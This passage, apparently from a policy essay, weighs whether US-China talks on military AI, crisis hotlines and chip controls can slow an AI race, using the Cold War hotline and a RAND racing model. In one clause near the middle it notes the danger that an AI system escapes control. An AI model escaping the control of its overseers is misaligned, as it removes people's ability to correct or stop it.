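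Regular meetings may help in other ways. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told the Associated Press (via ABC News) that the September summit's emphasis on working-level contacts suggested an effort to make stability between the two countries more durable. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues that Chinese models will soon match the best American ones at finding software flaws, and that misuse of either country's models could cause harm anywhere. Officials who deal with such a threat together would at least learn how the other side judges danger, which is some of the information each government lacks in a trust dilemma.

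Sceptics can answer with the same history. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 pushed Washington and Moscow towards both the hotline, which they set up in June 1963, and the test ban, which they signed two months later. The hotline didn't stop the arms race. The Soviet Union went from roughly 100 intercontinental missiles in 1963 to about 1,500 in 1972.

Making racing safer may even make restraint less attractive. In RAND's model, with a gain from racing of 16 and a shared cost of 40, each state has to be 40 per cent sure that its rival will hold back before it does the same. If warnings and crisis lines prevented enough dangerous misunderstandings to cut the shared cost to 20, that threshold would rise to 80 per cent. Two states that are going to race anyway are still much better off with a crisis line. The real effect should also be smaller, because a crisis line probably does little about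 the danger that a system escapes control.

American officials have not presented the talks as a step towards slowing down. Bessent said the agreement on military AI had nothing to do with competition, and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Three days before the leaders met in Shenzhen, the US government further restricted China's access to advanced chips. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) saw the new restrictions as a test of the improved relationship.

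Chen, a commentator quoted by Asia Times, had called the American approach a tactical manoeuvre before the midterm elections and predicted that Washington's containment of China would become more obvious afterwards. The new restrictions came 13 days after the vote, which fits the prediction but would also fit a government that had always meant to combine crisis talks with competition, as Bessent said it did.

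Another weakness is that a quarrel over tariffs or rare earths could stop the AI dialogue if it continues inside the economic talks where it began. The two countries have shown they can match concessions in those talks. According to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, the United States eased some chip controls while China suspended controls on rare earths until November 2026. Both concessions were easy to see and reverse, and neither required anyone to slow AI development.

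Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December. A published list of reportable incidents, with named offices to receive the alerts, would make the channel usable but would not slow the race. To slow it, the two governments would have to agree on a test result that obliges either of them to stop training a model. Trump told NBC after the Shenzhen meeting that he and Xi had not yet defined their "minimum guardrails".
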